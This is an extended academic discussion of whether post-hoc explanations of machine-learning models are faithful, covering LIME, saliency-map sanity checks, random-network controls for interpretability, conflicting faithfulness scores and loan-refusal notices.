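Sullivan agrees that an idealisation isn't faulty just because it is false, and asks how to tell a successful one from a deceptive one. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later removed. Like the gas law, the model contained a deliberate falsehood, but this one distorted what people wanted to learn from the model.

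Sullivan's framework covers an explanation's purpose, the kind of idealisation it uses and why that kind is justified, the standards that govern it, the tests that apply those standards, and how users see the result. An idealisation succeeds only if it is adequate on each point and the points fit together.

LIME's problems start with its purpose, which is to establish users' trust. An explanation that serves one kind of trust may not serve another. A patient can trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while other people trust a decision only once they understand the reasons for it.

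For the kind of idealisation, Sullivan takes as a working hypothesis that LIME aims at what philosophers call minimalist idealisation, which may distort only things that make no difference to the result. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can add terms for the interactions between molecules, and each further term contributes vanishingly little. To test whether an explanation meets it too, Sullivan considers three rules, where *b* is the black box and *e* the explanation model:

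- **Map:** *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*.
- **Elimination:** *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is all the features of an input and *Y* is any set of features that the explanation marks as irrelevant. Removing them must leave the decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

The agreement figures show that LIME fails the map rule. Passing would not be enough anyway, because the rule ignores which features the surrogate uses. Elimination is closer to what people want from an explanation. If LIME marks the animal as irrelevant and the snow as decisive, the classifier should still output "wolf" when someone blanks out the animal.

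Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests for elimination exactly, although Jacovi and Goldberg describe similar tests, in which researchers erase the least relevant words and expect the decision to stay the same. There is indirect evidence against LIME, however, because researchers have built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP hide the most important feature. Sullivan concludes that both methods probably distort more than is justified.

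The elimination rule also conflicts with Fleisher's third sign. LIME's formula may give a feature almost no weight because small changes to it have no effect, even though removing it entirely could reverse the decision. Fleisher counts this focus on small changes as a benefit, but under the elimination rule it is a failure. The right verdict depends on whether the user wants to know what a small change would do or what the decision was based on.

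Those two purposes can require very different explanations. Suppose that race made the biggest difference to a loan refusal. Advice on how to get the loan next time cannot usefully mention race, so it might recommend paying off a debt. Sullivan would accept this as advice if the lender makes clear that the debt is not the reason for the refusal. Presenting it as the reason would deceive the applicant. Presentation matters more here than in physics, where people who use an idealisation generally know where it departs from the truth.

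One remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions. An attack designed to fool LIME did not work against SHAP, although one designed for SHAP also affected LIME. But somebody has to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and several explanations can confuse people. Sullivan thinks this approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

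### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep proving that explanation methods are not perfectly faithful, since researchers can nearly always find a case where a method fails. They propose two ways of grading faithfulness instead. One is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might be adequate for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions. The other is to grade it separately for different regions of the input space, since a method that is unreliable overall might still be reliable for certain groups of similar inputs or a single input.

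Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, give the second idea a precise form. They treat a local explanation of a classifier *f* at an input *x* as a pair (*R*ₓ, *g*ₓ), where *R*ₓ is a region around *x* and *g*ₓ is a simple classifier meant to match *f* there. The local loss is the share of cases in the region on which the two disagree:

*L*(*x*) = Pr[*g*ₓ(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ ∈ *R*ₓ]

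If the region contains only *x*, the loss can be zero, but the explanation is worthless because it only repeats the output. If the region is the whole input space, *g*ₓ has to replace *f* entirely, which is the first horn of Rudin's dilemma. Useful explanations cover a region between these extremes, and we learn little from a low loss unless we also know the region's size.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg grade a method as a whole by choosing a tolerance γ and reporting the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ. They reject averaging the local loss over all inputs because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

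Suppose two methods each explain 1,000 loan decisions. Method A has a local loss of 5% for every applicant. Method B has no loss for 900 applicants and a loss of 50% for the other 100. Both have an average loss of 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, A has no unacceptable explanations and B has 100. With a tolerance of 4%, all 1,000 of A's explanations are unacceptable, while B still has only 100. Which method looks more faithful therefore depends on the tolerance, and mathematics alone does not determine what tolerance to use.

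The grade also doesn't show whom the errors affect. The 100 applicants might be scattered at random, or they might all have short credit histories. The grade would be the same, but in the second case the lender would be giving one group bad explanations, much as the Dutch model's error fell on farmers. The grade doesn't distinguish an error about a trivial feature from one that conceals the use of race, either. Someone has to decide which errors matter before a grade can show that an explanation is good enough.

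### One decision or a general pattern

Rudin's dilemma is most convincing for a person who wants to contest a single decision. A refused applicant needs to know whether their own explanation is correct, and learning that 90% of the lender's explanations are correct helps little. Someone with access to the model could test the explanation directly, for instance by resubmitting the application with one detail changed, but outsiders usually cannot. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditors who see only decisions and explanations may need an enormous number of them, because they need several cases in the same small region. With many features, these regions are often so small that hardly any two cases share one.

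The applicant may learn very little even from a correct explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions that the model could be, given its output for one input. Knowing the explanation may rule out some of these functions. The paper calls an explanation informative if the remaining functions allow fewer patterns of output on a sample of other inputs than the original set did.

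Several common kinds of explanation are provably uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. For gradients, the proof changes any candidate function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input so that it has the reported gradient there. The function's outputs on the sample stay the same, so knowing the gradient doesn't narrow down what those outputs could be.

The same holds for ordinary counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £40,000". This can be true, but it does not show the applicant what would happen at £41,000 unless they know that the model is fairly simple. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative, because every closer case gets the original decision, but practical search methods do not guarantee this. The proofs cover only tables of data, not language models. They suggest that lenders should also tell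 applicants how simple or stable the model is.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, similarly conclude that an implausible explanation doesn't prove a decision wrong. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chance of approval, the applicant can reasonably object that this makes no sense. But the objection shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near this application, and the refusal itself may still be right.

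Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. Equally well-supported models may give different results for the applicant, the lender may hold incorrect data that changed the result, or it may have neglected facts that would overturn the decision. None of these explains how the model works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that information about the model's uncertainty can also help an applicant's case without explaining anything. Conversely, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that an applicant who is told only "insufficient credit history" cannot check whether the assessment is accurate.

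Rudin's conclusion therefore holds for the person contesting a decision. A further reason is that even a perfectly faithful explanation might not be enough. Rudin's remedy does help with incorrect data. If clerks mistype 1% of the many entries that COMPAS needs, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With three rules, a defendant needs only a minute to check an age and a number of prior offences against them.

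Doctors are in a different position because they use a system for many patients. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to Rudin and other critics that an approximate explanation can still be useful. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. The first result shows that explanations can improve decisions, which is a reason to use them but not evidence that they are true. The second is more relevant to Fleisher's claim, because predicting the effect of a change is part of what Fleisher means by understanding.

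The dilemma does not hold for a researcher who is looking for a pattern. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can look at LIME's output for fifty pictures, then put the same animals on grass and see whether the labels change. A few wrong explanations may waste time but don't undermine the result, because the developer tests the classifier rather than LIME's formula. Günther and colleagues likewise accept local explanations as a heuristic for debugging and exploring data. Their proofs show that even many such explanations cannot exclude a complex function with certainty, but leave open whether they could exclude one with high probability.

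The pattern is then a finding about the model. By Oh and Jin's argument, the classifier's use of snow is not evidence of what makes an animal a wolf.

The dilemma still applies when a researcher wants a guarantee rather than a pattern. A single exception refutes the claim that a hiring model never uses an applicant's sex, and a surrogate that agrees with the model on 99% of applications cannot rule one out.

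## Why is a convincing explanation not yet evidence about the model?

Most people who rely on an explanation don't know how often such explanations are wrong, and judge it by whether it makes sense to them or whether they make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary explanation system that does well on both criteria but contains nothing true about how the model works.

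The system produces heat-maps, which colour the words that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. In fact it chooses what to colour at random, from the content words when the output is correct and from the punctuation marks when it is wrong. A heat-map that highlights "treaty" and "border" looks reasonable and one that highlights two commas does not, so people trust the correct outputs more than the wrong ones.

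Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and its heat-maps highlight punctuation only when it is wrong. Someone who always accepts the model's answer is right 80 times, while someone who reverses it whenever the heat-map highlights punctuation is right 100 times. The heat-maps therefore carry information about whether each answer is correct. But a green or red light could carry the same information without showing which words the model used, so the improvement isn't evidence that the heat-maps show this either.

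The example is extreme, because a system that could tell which answers were wrong could correct them. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that any correlation between how sensible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's decisions. For instance, a method might produce tidy heat-maps when the model is confident and scattered ones when it is not. Better decisions would then show that the correlation exists, but not whether the highlighted words affected the model's answer.

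This rules out experiments in which people do the model's own task with its help. Experimenters could still ask people to predict what the model would do if a highlighted word were removed, because the imaginary heat-maps would not help with that prediction.

### Agreement with experts

Many researchers replace users' opinions with expert annotations, which seem more objective. Radiologists might outline the diseased part of an X-ray, and the researchers then measure how well a saliency map matches the outline. A common score is intersection over union, the area the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover together.

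Oh and Jin point out that agreement with such annotations confirms an explanation only if we assume the model already tracks the disease. They discuss a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but saliency maps highlighted the image edges and the markers that show which side of the patient is which, among other things. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the maps were right about the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers helped the networks tell those sources apart. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

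A map that highlighted only the lungs would have agreed better with a radiologist's outline but been less faithful to these networks. Choosing between explanation methods by their agreement with radiologists could therefore have led someone to pick the less faithful one.

Even if the model had performed well at new hospitals, the experts' outlines would still not have been a safe standard. Oh and Jin consider a model that relies on how patients are positioned for the X-ray, in a world where sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones. The model passes every validation test because positioning and disease give the same answer for every available patient. To separate the two, researchers would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could create one by altering an image, or look for a ward that positions everyone alike, but either approach requires some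 knowledge of the disease or the hospitals. The outlines are a fair standard only if the model uses the same features as the experts, which is what the explanation was supposed to establish.

The same assumption is missing when scientists reason in the other direction, from the model to the world. Oh and Jin therefore argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not show how the world works. For example, a natural process might add two quantities and respond to whether the total is odd, while a parity network predicts the response by comparing the quantities' last digits. The network is always right, and a perfectly faithful explanation of it describes this comparison, but a scientist who concludes that nature also compares last digits is wrong.

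If another scientist had a network that adds, the same inference would lead to a true conclusion. That would be luck, because both scientists have a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation.

One reply is that scientists could build the known causal structure of the phenomenon into the network, so that a faithful explanation of the network has to describe that structure. Oh and Jin accept this, but note that the scientists have then supplied the structure themselves. The constraint also leaves open the details of each step, which the network may carry out in its own way.

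### Removing what the model learned

Users' opinions and expert outlines both bring in outside standards. A more direct test is to change the model and keep the input the same. If an explanation depends on what the model learned, it should change when someone erases the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into an experiment on image classifiers:

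1. Compute a saliency map for a picture using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map for the same picture again.
3. Continue down through the layers until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance.

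In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. If a map stays the same through all these changes, it is useless for finding faults in the model, because a developer would see the same map whether or not the model had a fault.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new pictures. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a CT scan's map, for example, stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

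The weight experiment gave different results for methods that look alike on paper:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How quickly the class score responds to the pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | How much the pixel's region supports the class in the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | The map stays almost the same |
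| Guided GradCAM | The GradCAM score times the Guided Backprop score | The map stays almost the same |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's own value | The map looks similar, but positive and negative scores get scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the picture, then multiplies by the pixel's difference from blank | The map looks similar, but positive and negative scores get scrambled |

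The last two methods show how misleading a visual check can be. In their maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. But when the comparison included the sign of each score, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values of the picture. In a standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the background pixels have the value zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradient is random.

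Adebayo and colleagues found a related effect in a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies one small filter across the whole picture. The saliency map traces edges even if the filter is random, because the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "bird", so a viewer can easily take it for the network's reason.

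### What passing and failing show

Passing the test is weak evidence for an explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of pure noise can get nearly the best possible score. One of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, called SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. Two independent noise maps have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero when *C* is small. A program that scattered random dots over each picture would pass without ever consulting the network. Gradients in many common networks also resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this helps to explain why they do so well. The test therefore cannot rank methods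 by quality.

A method can fail a sanity check for reasons other than ignoring the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. If they do, the correct maps for the two networks are similar, and a good method should produce similar maps and therefore fail the check.

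To separate the two cases, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew the correct maps would differ. In one, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object that belonged to a certain group. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Plain gradients gave the same result, so on these tasks the test is no reason to prefer them to Guided Backprop.

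Binder and colleagues give a further reason why good maps might not change much. A partly randomised network computes *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower, still-trained part and *g* is the randomised upper part. If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever *g* is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after the randomisation. In one of their pictures, the surface of a lake remained irrelevant throughout. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer leaves much of the computation intact.

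They also found that the test conflicts with another common one, which hides parts of the picture and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients on this second test.

The argument about φ does not apply once all the layers are random, and Guided Backprop's maps barely changed even then. Yona and Greenfeld's argument still refutes the general claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model. But a narrower form of the original result holds for ordinary pictures with one central object. The map would have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing, so it is not evidence of what the network learned, even if it happens to be correct.

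Researchers still use the test, but with these limits in mind. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a measure of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting the result of at least one of the two randomisation checks, and advises against relying on a largely insensitive method alone to support strong claims about a model's reasoning. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only alongside others. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it tested, the maps from before and after the last three layers were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, so the argument about φ may partly explain this result.

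The result can also depend on the measure of similarity. One map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fails on cosine similarity, because its similarity to the original was still 0.963 after randomisation, where 1 would mean identical proportions. It passes on two other measures, because the rank correlation had turned negative and the top tenth of image patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

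### Random networks as routine controls

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to explanations of language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied sparse autoencoders, whose directions get labels such as "Texas" from the inputs that activate them. They trained the autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from several randomised versions of the same models. In some versions, they replaced every weight with random numbers of a similar size.

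Each label's score came from a second language model, which read passages with certain words marked and judged which markings fitted the label. For the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar, but the gap was wider for the smallest.

In another control, Heap and colleagues kept all the trained weights but replaced each word's usual numerical representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell to near chance, far below those of a random network given ordinary text. The random network may have done better because it still gives each word a consistent representation, which lets an autoencoder find directions that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve such structure in the text or even amplify it, but leave open which matters more.

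The label "active on the word *Texas*" may accurately describe a direction in a random network, so a high score for the label is not evidence that the network has learned something about Texas.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed when they measured how widely each direction's activity was spread across different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the directions there stood for more abstract things, while in random networks each direction stayed active on only one or a few words. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

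Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the explanation tool, a sparse autoencoder, and left the language model unchanged. In one version they fixed the autoencoder's directions at random values. In another they let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, such as changing the country Paris is in without changing the language spoken there, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

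The close result for editing came from the version whose directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, so it could still learn a good deal. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. The experiment supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that these scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. It does not show that training makes no difference, and they describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of sparse autoencoders.

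*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as a routine control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one test in twenty gives a positive result by chance.

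The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. When this randomized model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper notes that the correlations are not expected to survive a correction for multiple tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. Even random weights give "awful" and "wonderful" different representations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

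The proposed control compares the trained network with many random ones. A researcher computes some score *T* for the explanation of the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to bring it just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

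The paper applies this to three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing at classifying film reviews. None did significantly better than probes on random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks at identifying nouns, verbs and so on.
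- **Geography.** A probe on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places. The score *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average, was already about 0.45 for the representations that enter the first layer. Random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the end. Trained layers improved it slightly, and by the last layers the difference from random was clear.

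A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Parts of speech, for example, are largely recoverable from the words themselves, and random layers preserve that information. The control measures what the trained layers add. In the geography task, the random networks kept the trained word representations, so the test measured only what the later layers added. Randomizing the word representations as well would have included their contribution in the measurement, and the paper recommends that researchers report which control they chose.

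Controls like these take little compute. Researchers don't need to retrain the model to test probes and saliency maps, and can often randomise a single block of layers or rotate the activations. They can extend the same approach to natural language autoencoders by starting them from false text and checking whether the reconstruction score drops.

But beating random networks is, as the paper says, a low bar. The result shows that an explanation reflects something the model learned in training, but the explanation may still describe it wrongly, especially since several incompatible explanations can fit the same model.

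### What people can judge

None of these controls involves human judgement, but explanations are for people. An exact account of a network is no better than the list of weights if nobody can follow it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and it exempts usability studies from its statistical framework because they measure what people understand. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider measuring usefulness important. In the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists found lesions more accurately with saliency maps, a benefit that a test on random networks could not have measured.

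Researchers disagree more about whether they should also value explanations for being plausible. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that they should not. In a survey it cites, 68 of the 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The paper collects six reasons people give for valuing plausibility. They say that plausible explanations are easier to understand and make a system more transparent and more trustworthy. They also say that people judge one another's explanations by plausibility, and that a plausible explanation may indicate that the model has learned the features humans use, or that its prediction is correct.

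The paper's reply on transparency is decisive. Once the explanation is fixed, how convincing people find it depends only on the explanation and their own beliefs, so their reaction cannot reveal whether it describes the model correctly. The paper accepts that plausible explanations help understanding but denies that they are necessary for it, since people can understand an explanation and still find it absurd.

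A plausible explanation tends to make people trust the decision it accompanies, even when the decision is wrong. The paper calls plausible explanations of wrong decisions misleading, and argues that choosing explanation methods for their plausibility produces more of them. If every explanation is convincing, people accept every output and do no better than the model alone, which in the earlier example is right 80 times out of 100. The paper also cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that hid a bail model's unfair features increased trust in the model among 47 law students.

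The paper instead proposes using plausibility to help people know when to rely on the model. Developers could try to make explanations look plausible when the prediction is right and implausible when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat-maps do this. The proposal excludes them only because it assumes that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, and that assumption needs a separate test.

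Under that assumption, the fifth reason becomes a good one. A faithful explanation can show whether a model uses the features an expert would use, which is useful to know either way. The explanation of the wolf classifier highlighted the snow, and it was valuable because that was implausible. If developers had tuned the method to agree with human outlines, it would have highlighted the wolf and hidden the fault.

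## What do faithfulness scores measure, and why do they disagree?

When a heat-map marks the snow in a picture of a wolf, a developer can cover the snow and check whether the network still outputs "wolf". Researchers have built dozens of faithfulness scores on this idea. To compute one, they change part of the input, run the model again and compare the new output with the old one, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. But two such scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so someone has to decide which score to use.

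*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses three faithfulness scores to show how this happens. Here, *s*(**x**) is the score the model gives, on input **x**, to the output it chose, for example the probability of "wolf".

Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity in 2019 for feature attributions. It treats the attribution **a** as a prediction: if someone perturbs the input by **I**, the score should fall by **a**·**I**. Where the perturbation deletes words, **a**·**I** is simply the sum of the deleted words' numbers. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted fall and the observed one:

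infidelity = 𝔼[(**a**·**I** − [*s*(**x**) − *s*(**x** − **I**)])²]

The average runs over whatever perturbations the tester chooses, and lower is better.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for rationales in 2020:

sufficiency = *s*(whole input) − *s*(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = *s*(whole input) − *s*(input without the rationale)

If the selected words are enough to produce the output, deleting all the others should change it little, so lower sufficiency is better. If the output depends on the selected words, deleting them should change it a lot, so higher comprehensiveness is better. Researchers also apply both scores to attributions, usually by taking the few features with the highest numbers as the rationale.

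### A reversal in three words

Imagine a model that reads the film review "Superb, never better" and outputs the probability that it is positive. Call "superb" A, "better" B and "never" C. A tester deletes words and records the following:

| Words left in | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, never better (ABC) | 0.9 |
| superb (A) | 0.9 |
| better (B) | 0.5 |
| never better (BC) | 0.8 |
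| superb, never (AC) | 0.3 |

Suppose one method returns "superb" as the rationale and another returns "better". The sufficiency scores are 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for "superb" and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for "better", so "superb" is more faithful by this measure. The comprehensiveness scores are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for "superb" and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for "better", so "better" is more faithful by this measure.

Both results are correct. "Superb" is enough for a positive output by itself, but the output stays positive without it, because "never better" is positive too. "Better" alone doesn't indicate either sentiment, but removing it leaves "superb, never" and the output turns negative. Someone who asks which word the output was based on could be asking which word is enough by itself or which word the output depends on.

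One might suspect that the reversal depends on an oddity of this model, in which adding "never" to "superb" lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and three attributions for the same output. The whole input scores 20, and the rationale is the two features with the highest numbers:

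| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is best on a different score. The first predicts exactly the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points, and this attribution ranks last on both of the other scores.

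### What the tests assume about models

Heat-maps and the deletion tests used with them depend on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others, and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg, who call this the linearity assumption, found it in the literature and do not endorse it.

No attribution with one number per word can predict the effect of every deletion in the film review. Deleting "better" lowers the score by 0.6, so "better" must get 0.6. Deleting "better" and "never" together leaves the score at 0.9, so their numbers must add up to zero and "never" must get −0.6. But then deleting "never" alone should raise the score from 0.9 to 1.5, which is impossible because the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The attribution with the lowest infidelity therefore depends on how often the tester deletes single words and how often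 pairs.

A different family of tests changes the input slightly and looks at what happens to the explanation. These tests rely on the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method then fails if it explains two similar inputs differently although the model gives them similar outputs. In one version, the tester adds the same constant to every input and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are better at refuting a method than at confirming it, because confirmation would require a huge number of inputs, perhaps all of them. (They also find tests that take equal predictions to mean equal reasoning, which is a separate matter.)

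A refutation is only as reliable as the test's assumption. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who owes more than £20,000 or has a credit history shorter than 24 months. One applicant owes £20,100 and has a history of 25 months. Another owes £19,900 and has a history of 23 months. The applicants are almost the same, but the model refuses the first for the debt and the second for the short history. A faithful method has to explain the two refusals differently, so it would score worse on a test that assumes similar applicants should get similar explanations.

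### Choices that "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues think that disagreements like the one over "superb" and "better" come from the requirement itself. They describe a score by the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original, the rule for assessing the model's response to each, and the way the tester combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published scores in this form and show that each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Six of them are enough to show the pattern:

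| Score | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The predicted change is close to the observed one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, set to a baseline | Sets with larger totals in the attribution cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
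| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | The top-ranked features removed, a few more at each step | The score falls | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Noise added to the top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale removed | The score stays high | One comparison |

Small differences between the rows can change an explanation's rating. If an explanation names a word that lowers the model's score for its output, deleting the word raises that score. This counts against the explanation under comprehensiveness but in its favour under PGI, which ignores the direction of the change.

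The argument for leaving these choices open is that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can check an explanation's accuracy without knowing what the explanation is supposed to mean. A rationale is only a list of words. One reader may take it to mean that the output depends on those words, and another that those words were enough to produce the output. An attribution is even more ambiguous, because people use it to predict the effect of changes, to rank features and to pick out the top few. Jacovi and Goldberg were close to this view in 2021 when, as Shanklin and colleagues note, they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to look for one score that is correct in general. A developer or auditor should ask which score fits the way people will use the explanation, and should be able to defend the answer.

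### Why was the loan refused?

Their test case is the notice that an American creditor must send after refusing someone credit. Since 1976, the notice has had to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2025 the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on applying this requirement to complex algorithms, but the requirement remains in force.

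In 2022 researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick the reasons when a learned model makes the decision, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile, which is an applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Start from the reference and switch the factors one by one to the applicant's values, noting how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. Average each factor's effect over every possible order of switching.
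4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure picks the same factors as a version of faithfulness correlation. Using it therefore means accepting a particular definition of faithfulness, which the law and its purposes may or may not support.

They largely settle which reference profile to use. The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them. One of the regulator's own example methods makes a similar comparison, with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The choice can change the notice, because the largest gap between the applicant and an outstanding profile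 might be in a factor on which the applicant was already good enough. The bank's procedure permits a reference near the threshold, so Shanklin and colleagues are advising on how to use it.

Factors that interact are harder to score. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 (in log-odds, the scale on which the procedure works), but neither has any effect alone. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. In half of all orders, the short history is switched after heavy use and gets the whole 4. In the other half, heavy use is switched later and gets the 4, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons therefore names the missed payment and the inquiries.

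But correcting either the short history or the heavy use alone would lower the applicant's risk by 4, more than correcting any other single factor. If the record of heavy use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The law is meant partly to help people find errors and improve their applications, and here the procedure works against both aims.

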